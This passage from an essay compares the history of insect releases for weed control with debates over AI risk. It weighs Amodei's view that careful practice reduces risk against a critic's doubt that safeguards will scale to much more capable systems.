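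The record of biological control also partly supports Amodei's view that care can reduce risk. Sustained attack on non-target plants became much rarer among newer weed control agents, probably in part because practitioners tested more native plants. But they had decades of failures to learn from, and each failure was limited to the places an insect could reach. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's AI systems but doubts that good practice will be enough for much more capable ones. The history of insect releases cannot settle that dispute because no released insect was much more capable than earlier ones.
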